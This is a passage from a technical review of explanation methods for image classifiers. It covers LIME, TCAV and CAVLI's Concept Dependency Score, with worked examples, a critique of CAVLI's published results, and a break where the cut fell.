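# Explaining image classifiers by combining local surrogate models with concept vectors, and where this falls short

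## How LIME and concept vectors each explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class for it, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", usually with a probability. Most are neural networks, which calculate the class using millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled pictures. Nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by reading those numbers, and a classifier may achieve high test accuracy by relying on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind the wolves in its training photographs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) are two methods for finding out what a trained classifier responds to. LIME marks the parts of one picture that raise or lower the probability of a class. TCAV measures whether a human concept, such as "stripes", raises the classifier's score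 for a class across pictures of that class.

LIME and concept vectors are both easier to follow if the network is cut in two at a layer the analyst chooses. The encoder, everything before the cut, turns the image $x$ into a vector of numbers $f(x)$, the activations of that layer. The head, everything after it, turns the activations into one raw score per class, the logit $h_k(f(x))$ for class $k$. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 1 for okapi become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes vision models in this way.

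LIME and TCAV are post-hoc methods, meaning that they explain a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read from the start, such as a small decision tree, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may reduce predictive power. LIME is model-agnostic. It only submits images and collects outputs, so it works on any classifier, but TCAV needs access to the network's internal activations and gradients.

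LIME and TCAV also differ in scope. LIME gives local explanations, which concern a single prediction, while TCAV gives global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) give a medical example. A local explanation shows why the model gave a particular patient a diagnosis, and a global one shows why it gives that diagnosis to a set of patients in general.

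### LIME: switching patches of the image on and off

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observed that a complicated model may behave simply in a small neighbourhood. A linear formula may describe well enough how a deep network's output changes when one photograph is altered slightly, even though it can't summarise the whole network. Such a formula is called a local surrogate, meaning a simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. By January 2025, Knab and colleagues had counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper, and their survey sorts the many variants by which step of the procedure they change.

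LIME first divides an image into superpixels, small connected patches of similar pixels that it will switch on or off as a unit, because single pixels mean nothing to a reader. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard software does this. An algorithm called quickshift treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that cluster together. A typical photograph yields around a hundred patches.

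LIME then makes altered copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel has an independent 50% chance of being painted over with its own average colour. A string of ones and zeros, the mask $z$, records which superpixels were left unchanged. (In the 2016 paper, LIME instead greyed superpixels out, and drew the number to keep at random before picking which ones.) The classifier returns its probability for the class under study for each copy. Explaining both "zebra" and "horse" requires fitting two surrogates, but both can use the same copies.

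Copies that have lost most of their patches hardly resemble the original, and a local explanation should not lean on them. LIME gives each copy a weight that falls with the number of missing patches. If $s$ of the $d$ patches are off, the default weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight drops. Which patches are missing makes no difference to the weight, and neither does their size.

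What remains is an ordinary weighted regression. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that bring a linear formula in the mask as close as possible to the classifier's probabilities $p(x_i)$ on the copies $x_i$:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i} \pi_i \left( p(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

The last term, the ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero, but only slightly with the default $\lambda = 1$, a thousand copies and about a hundred patches. Ribeiro and colleagues state the aim more generally, as minimising $\mathcal{L}(p, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$ over some family of simple models $g$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's weighted error and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In their experiments $\Omega$ allowed at most $K$ non-zero coefficients, because readers cannot use an explanation with hundreds of terms.

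To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose we divide a zebra photograph into three superpixels: the striped flank, the head and the grass. This gives eight possible masks. The zebra probabilities below are made up, the weights come from the formula above, and the last column shows the fitted surrogate's values.

| Flank | Head | Grass | Weight | Zebra probability | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
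| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Without the ridge penalty, the regression gives the flank a coefficient of 0.62, the head 0.22 and the grass 0.07, with an intercept of −0.01. With a thousand coin-toss masks, each row would appear about 125 times, and the result would be the same apart from sampling noise. The surrogate's output is within 0.03 of the classifier's for every mask. According to this explanation, the classifier labels the image a zebra mostly because of the flank, somewhat because of the head, and hardly at all because of the grass.

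Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when the bandwidth is large, so that all copies count about equally, a patch's coefficient approaches the classifier's average output with the patch on minus its average output with the patch off. In the table, the average output is 0.7625 with the flank on and 0.1425 with it off, a difference of 0.62. They also studied a toy detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of some shape is lit. When the shape spreads over $p$ patches, each receives a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two patches and 0.125 for four. A patch can therefore have a modest coefficient even when the prediction requires it.

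Users rarely look at the coefficients themselves, and the software usually highlights the few superpixels with the largest positive ones, sometimes adding the most negative ones in another colour. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows a typical run in which the network Inception v3 labels a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The segmentation yields 11 patches, and two neighbouring patches dominate with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. In the original LIME paper, an Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The highlighted region was the fretboard, which made the mistake look reasonable in a way that a probability alone could not.

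In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, including a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Before seeing any explanation, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and the flaw was gross, but it does show that LIME can expose such a flaw. LIME only highlighted patches of background, which the students themselves identified as snow.

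### Concept vectors and TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that lets the user name a concept at the start. Given a concept, such as stripes, and a class, such as zebra, the method measures how sensitive the classifier's zebra score is to stripes. The user defines the concept with examples, so it need not be among the labels or annotations the network was trained on.

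Learning a concept vector takes two sets of images. One shows the concept, such as striped fabric and striped walls for "striped". The other contains random pictures, normally drawn from the network's training data. Neither set has to be large. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine for each concept when they tested whether "arms" matter to the class "dumbbell". They found that arms do matter, consistent with other researchers' earlier observation that the network associated dumbbells with arms. *TCAV Image*, a zebra tutorial for the software library Captum, uses 120 striped pictures and several sets of 120 random pictures, which are distinct from both the striped ones and the zebras.

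The encoder maps every picture in both piles to a point in activation space. A linear classifier, a small auxiliary model separate from the network under study, then fits a flat boundary between the striped points and the random points. The concept vector $v$, or concept activation vector (CAV), is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The auxiliary classifier scores activations as more stripe-like when they are moved along $v$. The original software fits the boundary with a support vector machine by default. Logistic regression also works, as does subtracting the mean of the random points from the mean of the striped points. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, find that these methods produce very similar vectors.

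If the boundary separates pictures held back from the fitting well, the activations contain information about the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every depth of the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. Good separation doesn't show whether the head uses that information, a distinction that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) draw clearly in *α-TCAV*. TCAV uses a derivative to test this.

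Take a photograph of a zebra with activations $f(x)$, and nudge them a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$. The zebra logit changes a little. The ratio of the change in the logit to the size of the nudge, as the nudge shrinks to nothing, is the image's conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x)+\varepsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

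Here $C$ is the concept, $k$ is the class and $\nabla h_k$ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the class's logit with respect to each activation. If a layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Moving the activations by 0.1 along the stripes vector would then raise the zebra logit by about 0.18. The same dot product applies to real layers, which have thousands of activations. What this sensitivity reveals about a decision is disputed, as discussed later.

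The size of a sensitivity has no natural scale, so TCAV discards it and keeps the sign. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. Scores near 1 mean that a step towards the concept raises the class logit for almost every image, scores near 0 that it almost never does, and scores near 0.5 that there is no consistent direction.

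A score on its own proves little, because the method would still produce a concept vector and a score if unrelated pictures replaced the striped ones. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, with a stricter threshold (the Bonferroni correction) to allow for multiple tests.

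Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published software instead compares the scores from the concept vectors with scores from random vectors, which are made from random images in place of concept images. They followed the code after consulting the original researchers. Comparing with random vectors seems more sensible, since it does not require assuming that a meaningless direction will score 0.5 on average.

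*Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives a worked example with this software. It tests the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" against the class "zebra" at one middle layer, with 50 images per set, ten random sets and a significance level of 0.05. Striped and zigzagged pass, and dotted fails. The zigzag result is plausible given what a zebra's coat looks like. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that dots received a high score for zebra at some layers, but the significance test rejected those vectors. They also found, as expected, that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. An unwelcome finding was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

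### Where, and what

LIME's output is a set of image regions. In the zebra photograph, it can highlight the flank, but it does not show whether the classifier responded to the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the belly, because all three occupy the same superpixels. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, make the same criticism of image heatmaps in general, which show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. A reader can easily infer what was recognised when the highlighted region is snow behind a wolf, but this may be much harder when it is a texture in a medical scan.

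An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how easily people can misjudge which concept a heatmap shows. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then used accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether each network relied on the caption or the object. TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty crowd workers who saw heatmaps of the same networks correctly identified whether the caption or the object mattered more only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The heatmaps came from two gradient-based methods, not LIME, so the figure does not carry over directly. Still, the workers only had to choose between two candidates, which is easier than naming a concept unprompted.

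Heatmaps also do not combine into an explanation of a whole class. If the ears are brighter on one cat's map than on another's, it is unclear what follows about ears and cats in general. TCAV was designed for class-wide questions, but it explains less about individual images. A stripes score of 0.8 for zebras does not show whether a particular zebra image is among the 80% or the other 20%. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) note in *Visual-TCAV* that TCAV cannot measure how much a concept contributed to a specific prediction or show where in the image the concept is. TCAV does compute a conceptual sensitivity for each image as an intermediate step, but this is a single number with no location.

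Neither method alone can show whether a classifier labelled a particular photograph a zebra because of its stripes. LIME locates the regions that influenced the prediction for that photograph but doesn't identify them as stripes, while TCAV can test the influence of stripes but only across zebra images in general. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) aims to answer the full question by applying both methods to the same superpixels.

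## Combining the two: the Concept Dependency Score

If a classifier labels a photograph a zebra because of its stripes, the patches that matter to the prediction should be the same ones that matter to the concept "stripes". CAVLI makes two heatmaps of the photograph over the same superpixels, a decision map and a concept map, and scores how closely they agree. Shukla and colleagues published the method as a short workshop paper. Shukla's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), repeats the algorithm and the result tables.

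### The nine steps

To run CAVLI, the analyst supplies a trained network, a layer, a class, one photograph and a set of example images for one concept.

1. Learn the concept vector $v$ from the example images, as in TCAV.
2. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
3. Make many copies of the photograph, masking a random subset of the superpixels in each.
4. Calculate the conceptual sensitivity of every copy.
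5. Fit a local surrogate that predicts this sensitivity from which superpixels are present. Its coefficients $\alpha$, one per superpixel, are the concept map.
6. Record the classifier's output for the class on every copy.
7. Fit a local surrogate that predicts the class output from the same masks. Its coefficients $\beta$ are the decision map.
8. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\gamma$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
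9. Multiply $\gamma$ by the conceptual sensitivity of the original, unmasked photograph. The product is the Concept Dependency Score (CDS).

The decision map is an ordinary LIME explanation. CAVLI's addition is to run LIME's regression again on the same copies with a different target. With the masks $z_{ij}$ as before, and $p_k$ for the output for class $k$, the two surrogates are

$$S_{C,k}(x_i) \approx \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j z_{ij}, \qquad p_k(x_i) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij},$$

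and the score for the photograph $x$ is

$$\mathrm{CDS}(x) = \gamma \, S_{C,k}(x), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sum_j (\alpha_j-\bar\alpha)(\beta_j-\bar\beta)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\alpha_j-\bar\alpha)^2 \sum_j (\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2}} .$$

CAVLI computes its superpixels with SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) instead of quickshift. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the patches barely change. The resulting patches are roughly equal in size, which suits CAVLI because the Pearson correlation weights all patches equally, whatever their size.

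Shukla and colleagues don't specify several settings, including the number of copies, the number of superpixels and what replaces a masked patch. Shukla's thesis mentions blurring. The replacement could affect the result, since a patch of grass stays green when blurred but not when blacked out.

CAVLI needs a gradient as well as a prediction for each copy, so it only works on classifiers whose gradients are available, whereas LIME works on any classifier. The gradients do not depend on the concept, so an analyst testing ten concepts on one photograph can compute them once and reuse them. Each concept then requires one dot product per copy and one small regression.

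### A buffalo on grassland

Shukla and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a buffalo on grassland, which becomes a cow in the thesis. The worry is that the network recognises the field and not the animal. Suppose the photograph has only four superpixels and the two surrogates give these made-up coefficients:

| Superpixel | Concept map (grassland) | Decision map (buffalo) |
|---|---|---|
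| Near grass | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Far grass | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Animal | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both columns average 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves (0.35, 0.05, −0.20, −0.20) for the concept map and (0.25, 0.15, −0.25, −0.15) for the decision map. The products of matching entries add up to 0.175, and the squares add up to 0.205 and 0.170. The correlation is therefore 0.175 / √(0.205 × 0.170), or about 0.94. If the photograph's sensitivity to grassland is 0.5, its CDS is about 0.47. An analyst would take this as a warning, especially because the animal itself adds nothing to the buffalo prediction.

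If the network instead relies on the animal, with a decision map of (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the correlation with the same concept map falls to −0.60 and the CDS falls to −0.30.

Shukla and colleagues multiply by the sensitivity so that relevant concepts score higher. Two maps can match by chance even if the class output barely responds to the concept, and a sensitivity near zero then keeps the score close to zero. But the multiplication makes the score harder to interpret. If the sensitivity in the last example were −0.5, so that a step towards grassland lowered the buffalo output, the CDS would be +0.30. This positive score would suggest that the classifier depends on grassland, even though the maps disagree and the concept counts against the class. A negative CDS is also ambiguous unless the analyst checks which factor is negative.

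The score also has no natural scale because, as Schrouff and colleagues pointed out, conceptual sensitivity has none. Multiplying all the activations of a layer by ten and dividing the weights that follow by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but makes every sensitivity at that layer ten times smaller, so the CDS of 0.47 becomes 0.047. It is therefore reasonable to compare two concepts at one layer of one network, but not to compare CDS values from different networks. The correlation has the opposite defect of ignoring size altogether, so a concept map ten times fainter than the one in the table would give the same 0.94.

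### Reading the heatmaps

An analyst can also display the coefficients as two heatmaps side by side, one for the decision and one for the concept. If both are bright over the grass, the network may be using the field as a shortcut. If the decision map is bright over the animal and the concept map over the grass, there is less reason to worry. Shukla recommends reading the score and the heatmaps together, because a high score is reassuring for a concept that belongs to the task but a warning sign for a background or a social attribute such as race.

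The concept map shows which patches change the effect that a step towards grassland has on the buffalo output, which is not exactly where the concept is. Shukla and colleagues describe conceptual sensitivity as the similarity of the activation to the concept, but their formula contains the gradient of the class output instead of the activation. If a network's buffalo output rose by the same amount with such a step in every picture, masking the grass would leave the sensitivity unchanged, and the concept map would be blank over a field of grass.

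Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, had already built a map that is meant to show where the concept is. They slid a black 30-by-30-pixel square across the image and recorded how the output of the concept's own linear classifier changed, without involving the class. To check the result against known answers, they generated 7,500 synthetic images of small shapes, such as stars and hexagons, inside larger shapes, and stored a mask of where each of ten concepts was.

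On their best network, the maps covered 68% of the true concept area on average, but the area shared by map and mask was only 26% of the area covered by either. Two variants using gradients covered 38% and 36%. Lucieri and colleagues then tried photographs from CelebA, which has 202,599 celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They found that the maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general and the maps for "bald" often marked hats. These findings help show what a concept vector has picked up, but Shukla and colleagues ran no such check on CAVLI's concept map. They offer the buffalo heatmaps as a qualitative illustration.

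### The experiments

The main experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Shukla and colleagues took the classes "zebra" and "basketball" and three networks, GoogleNet, ResNet-50 and one they call InceptionNet, and worked at the penultimate layer of each. They used 100 images per set and averaged the CDS over a class's images for each concept. Their hypothesis was that if these averages correlate with TCAV scores, the CDS captures how the model's decisions depend on concepts. These are the results:

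| Class and concept | GoogleNet CDS | GoogleNet TCAV | ResNet CDS | ResNet TCAV | Inception CDS | Inception TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra: stripes | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Zebra: grassland | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Zebra: indoor | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Zebra: horse | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Basketball: ball | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
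| Basketball: jersey | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Basketball: female | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Basketball: race | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The numbers in the table do not match the text. Shukla and colleagues write that stripes have the highest CDS for zebras on GoogleNet and ResNet, and that grassland is more strongly associated with the class on Inception. In the table, grassland is highest on GoogleNet and ResNet, and stripes are highest on Inception. They also write that "indoor" has the lowest score on GoogleNet and ResNet, but "horse" is lowest on GoogleNet, and the two are tied on ResNet. They say there are four concepts but list five, including "zigzagged" and "dotted", which have no scores.

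All of this recurs in Shukla's thesis two years later. Swapping the stripes and grassland headings would not fix it, because grassland would then have the highest TCAV score on all three networks, and according to the text, the two measures follow a similar trend.

The discrepancy matters because the hypothesis is about agreement. TCAV ranks stripes first on every network, while the CDS ranks grassland first on two of the three. Taken at face value, the table suggests that GoogleNet and ResNet depend more on grassland than on stripes to recognise a zebra. That would be an important finding if true, but Shukla and colleagues do not discuss it.

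The basketball results fit the paper's text better. The paper reports higher scores for "ball" and "jersey" and a lower one for "female". This is true on GoogleNet, but on ResNet "jersey" scores just below "race", and on Inception it has the lowest score of the four concepts, at 0.05, compared with 0.09 for "female".

The other experiment looks for a bias that the experimenters planted. Shukla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a selection of CelebA faces in which women smiled more often and men less often than in the full collection. They then averaged the CDS over four groups of test images:

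| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Not smiling | 0.005 | 0.007 |

They conclude that the scores reflect the bias, because smiling women score highest and smiling men lowest. The evidence for this is weak. They do not name the concept, though it is presumably gender, and they did not train a comparison classifier on balanced data, so the same pattern might appear without any planted bias. Men who are not smiling fit the skew as well as smiling women do, so one might expect them to score high too, but they score below women who are not smiling. The whole range is 0.009, and the paper does not indicate how much the scores vary within each group.

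### How much the agreement with TCAV shows

Shukla and colleagues do not report the correlation on which their hypothesis depends, but readers can calculate it from the tables. Across the 12 pairs of CDS and TCAV values for each class, it is 0.61 for zebra and 0.75 for basketball. Both correlations are positive, as predicted, but imprecise because there are so few pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.06 to 0.88 for zebra and from 0.31 to 0.93 for basketball.

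Pooling results from the three networks is also questionable because the scale of the CDS differs between them. Within single networks, the zebra correlation is 0.44 on GoogleNet, 0.96 on ResNet and 0.76 on Inception. For basketball, the correlations are 0.89, 0.64 and 0.98, respectively. Each correlation is based on four concepts.

The CDS and the TCAV score are almost guaranteed to agree somewhat, because both start from the conceptual sensitivity. If the heatmaps were removed by setting $\gamma$ to 1 for every image, the CDS would equal the sensitivity, and its average would probably still rise and fall with the TCAV score. Neither the paper nor the thesis compares the full CDS with the average sensitivity alone, which would be needed to show that the heatmaps contribute something.

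The test also doesn't check CAVLI's new contribution, the score for a single photograph. An average over 100 zebra photographs can match TCAV even if the individual scores are mostly noise.

TCAV is also a questionable benchmark for the CDS, as a later section explains. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a coloured square with a letter that gave away the class to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures, then tested each network on pictures with the wrong letter. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, so the networks relied on the objects to different degrees. Yet the TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in all but the network trained entirely on tagged pictures. A score that agreed perfectly with TCAV would therefore have missed these differences too.

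Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept's score absorbs the contribution of any concept correlated with it. CAVLI avoids one source of the variation between runs. TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and when an image's sensitivity is near zero, its sign can flip from one run to the next, however many random pictures go into the concept vector. The CDS uses the raw sensitivity, which Wenkmann and Garreau show stabilizes as the number of random pictures grows. But Shukla and colleagues give no error bars for either measure, so we can't tell whether the gap between 0.26 for grassland and 0.23 for stripes on ResNet reflects a real difference.

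A more basic problem is that the sensitivity may not vary at the chosen layer. In the usual versions of these networks, the logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations $a$, $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, so the gradient is $w_k$ for every image and the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v$ for every masked copy. The concept surrogate would then have coefficients of zero, and the Pearson correlation would be undefined. Since Shukla and colleagues obtained scores, they presumably either differentiated the probability instead of the logit or used "penultimate" for a somewhat earlier layer, but they do not specify which.

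Differentiating the probability would not help much. In a classifier with two classes, such as the smile detector, the slope of the probability $p$ along a concept vector at this layer is

$$S_C(x) = c\,p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr),$$

where $c$ depends on the concept but not on the image. The concept maps for gender, eyeglasses and any random direction would then be the same map multiplied by different constants. The correlation $\gamma$ could differ between concepts only in its sign, and that sign would cancel against the sign of $c$ in the final product. The CDS would rank concepts by the size of $c$, and the location of the concept in the photograph would play no part. With a thousand classes the algebra is less tidy, but the class probability still enters every concept's sensitivity as a common factor. The two maps may therefore be correlated before any concept comes into it.

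Comparing the scores with those from a random concept vector would show how large this effect is. Shukla and colleagues modelled their tests on the zebra and basketball tests of Schrouff and colleagues, who did include such a baseline. They shuffled the labels of the concept images, learned vectors from the shuffled sets and compared the resulting scores with the real ones. The baseline changed their conclusion about race and basketball. The TCAV scores were high, at 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. But on their own score, which adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the image, neither concept's result could be distinguished from those of the shuffled vectors. They cautioned that this does not prove the network unbiased.

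Shukla and colleagues cite the same work as having already found a link between race and the basketball class, and present their race scores of 0.18 to 0.24 as confirmation. Without a baseline, we cannot know whether a meaningless vector would also have scored 0.2.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether concept scores for single images help people. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with class-wide concept scores, and 82% when they also saw scores for the individual picture. This is good evidence that the kind of explanation CAVLI aims to provide can help, although the study tested a different score. Shukla and colleagues list user studies and more rigorous experiments as future work, and Shukla's chapter on CAVLI adds neither.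 Shukla does concede in the chapter that overlap between the maps is an association and need not be a cause.

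## Does overlap in the image show that a decision depends on a concept?

CAVLI rests on the idea that a decision based on a concept should draw on the patches that show it, but the Concept Dependency Score uses this idea in reverse. Shukla and colleagues treat a large overlap as evidence of dependence, and that inference needs four premises:

1. The concept map shows where the concept is in the photograph.
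2. The decision map shows which patches the classifier used.
3. The correlation between the maps measures how much they overlap.
4. If the maps overlap, the decision depends on the concept.

### What the concept map contains

The two maps describe different quantities. Garreau and Mardaoui showed in 2021 that for a smooth classifier, a patch's LIME coefficient is roughly the sum of its pixels' contributions. Each contribution is the difference between the pixel and its replacement, multiplied by the average slope of the class output as the image fades between its original and replacement versions. The approximation is loose for large networks. On Inception V3, LIME's top five patches and the formula's top five had a Jaccard index (shared patches divided by all patches in either list) of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for patches chosen at random.

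The decision map shows roughly how much each patch changes the class output, while the concept map shows how much each patch changes a slope. A striped flank can add a lot to the zebra logit without changing that slope, so the flank is bright on the decision map and dark on the concept map for stripes.

The penultimate layer is the extreme case, because the logit's slope there is usually the same for every masked copy, which makes the concept map zero. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for TCAV in *E-TCAV*: with a linear head, one concept vector can only produce a TCAV score of 0 or 1. They note that this usually applies to the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet.

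The CAVLI paper does not make clear which output Shukla and colleagues differentiated. Its TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, but averaging over many concept vectors could produce such values even with logits. The paper defines the network as a function that returns a class number, which has no useful gradient, and its formula for the sensitivity of class $k$ has no $k$ on the right-hand side. Shukla keeps the same formula in the thesis.

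If the analyst instead differentiates the probability in a two-class network, the sensitivity is $c\,p(1-p)$, as shown earlier, and only the constant $c$ depends on the concept. The three-patch zebra photograph from the first section shows what the shared concept map looks like. With all patches visible, $p$ is 0.90 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.09. With only the flank visible, $p$ is 0.60 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.24. Fitting the surrogate to all eight values, with the same weights as before, gives these coefficients for $c = 1$:

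| Superpixel | Decision map | Concept map, for any concept |
|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.62 | −0.035 |
| Head | 0.22 | −0.054 |
| Grass | 0.07 | −0.018 |

The correlation is −0.23 for any concept with a positive $c$ and +0.23 for any concept with a negative one. Multiplying by the photograph's sensitivity, $0.09c$, gives a CDS of about $-0.02\,|c|$ in both cases, so stripes, grassland and a random direction would all receive negative scores for this photograph. This happens because $p(1-p)$ rises with $p$ up to one half and then falls. The score tends to be negative if most copies have probabilities above one half and positive if most have probabilities below it, so its sign reflects the classifier's confidence. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also very small when the classifier is confident (about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$), which might explain why the CelebA scores were only 0.004 to 0.013.

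With more than two classes, concepts can have different maps. Let $a_j = w_j \cdot v$ be the effect of a step along the concept vector on the logit of class $j$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial v} = p_k\Big(a_k - \sum_j p_j a_j\Big) = \sum_{j \neq k} (a_k - a_j)\, p_k\, p_j .$$

Garreau and Mardaoui showed that LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. The concept map is therefore

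$$\alpha = \sum_{j \neq k} (a_k - a_j)\, m_{kj},$$

where $m_{kj}$ is the LIME map of the product $p_k p_j$. This product is large on copies where the classifier hesitates between classes $k$ and $j$. If a step towards stripes changes the zebra, horse and okapi logits by 2, −1 and 1.5, the concept map for stripes is 3 times the zebra–horse map plus 0.5 times the zebra–okapi map. Another concept would mix the same maps in other proportions. If horse is the only serious rival to zebra, one map dominates and the result is close to the two-class case. An analyst could compute any of these concept maps from the class probabilities and the numbers $a_j$, without knowing which patches activate the concept.

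Moving to an earlier layer avoids this degeneracy, because the slope then varies from copy to copy for reasons other than the class probabilities. But the map would still show changes in a slope. Fitting the surrogate to the concept response itself is more direct. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs of the retina. It masks superpixels, records how much a model's response for "lesion", "blood vessel" or "optic disc" changes, fits a surrogate to those changes, and compares the resulting map with reference regions. The surrogate explained 85% of the variation in the responses of a segmentation model, but reliability differed between concepts and between the two models tested.

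CAVLI could adopt this idea by using $f(x_i) \cdot v$, the activations' component along the concept vector, as the surrogate's target. This quantity varies between copies even at the penultimate layer. The map would then show which image regions affect this component, and these may still differ from the regions that contain the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that concept vectors can be entangled with other concepts and can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

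### How far to trust the decision map

Some theory supports the decision map. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image and LIME's settings. Their theorem requires a number of copies that grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ the bandwidth. With 100 patches and the default bandwidth of 0.25, this factor is about $6 \times 10^{41}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the default of 1,000 copies. But this appears to be far more than is needed in practice, since 1,000 copies gave coefficients close to the predicted limits in their experiments on handwritten digits.

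The limits themselves depend on what replaces a masked patch. For a linear classifier with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, the coefficient of patch $j$ converges to

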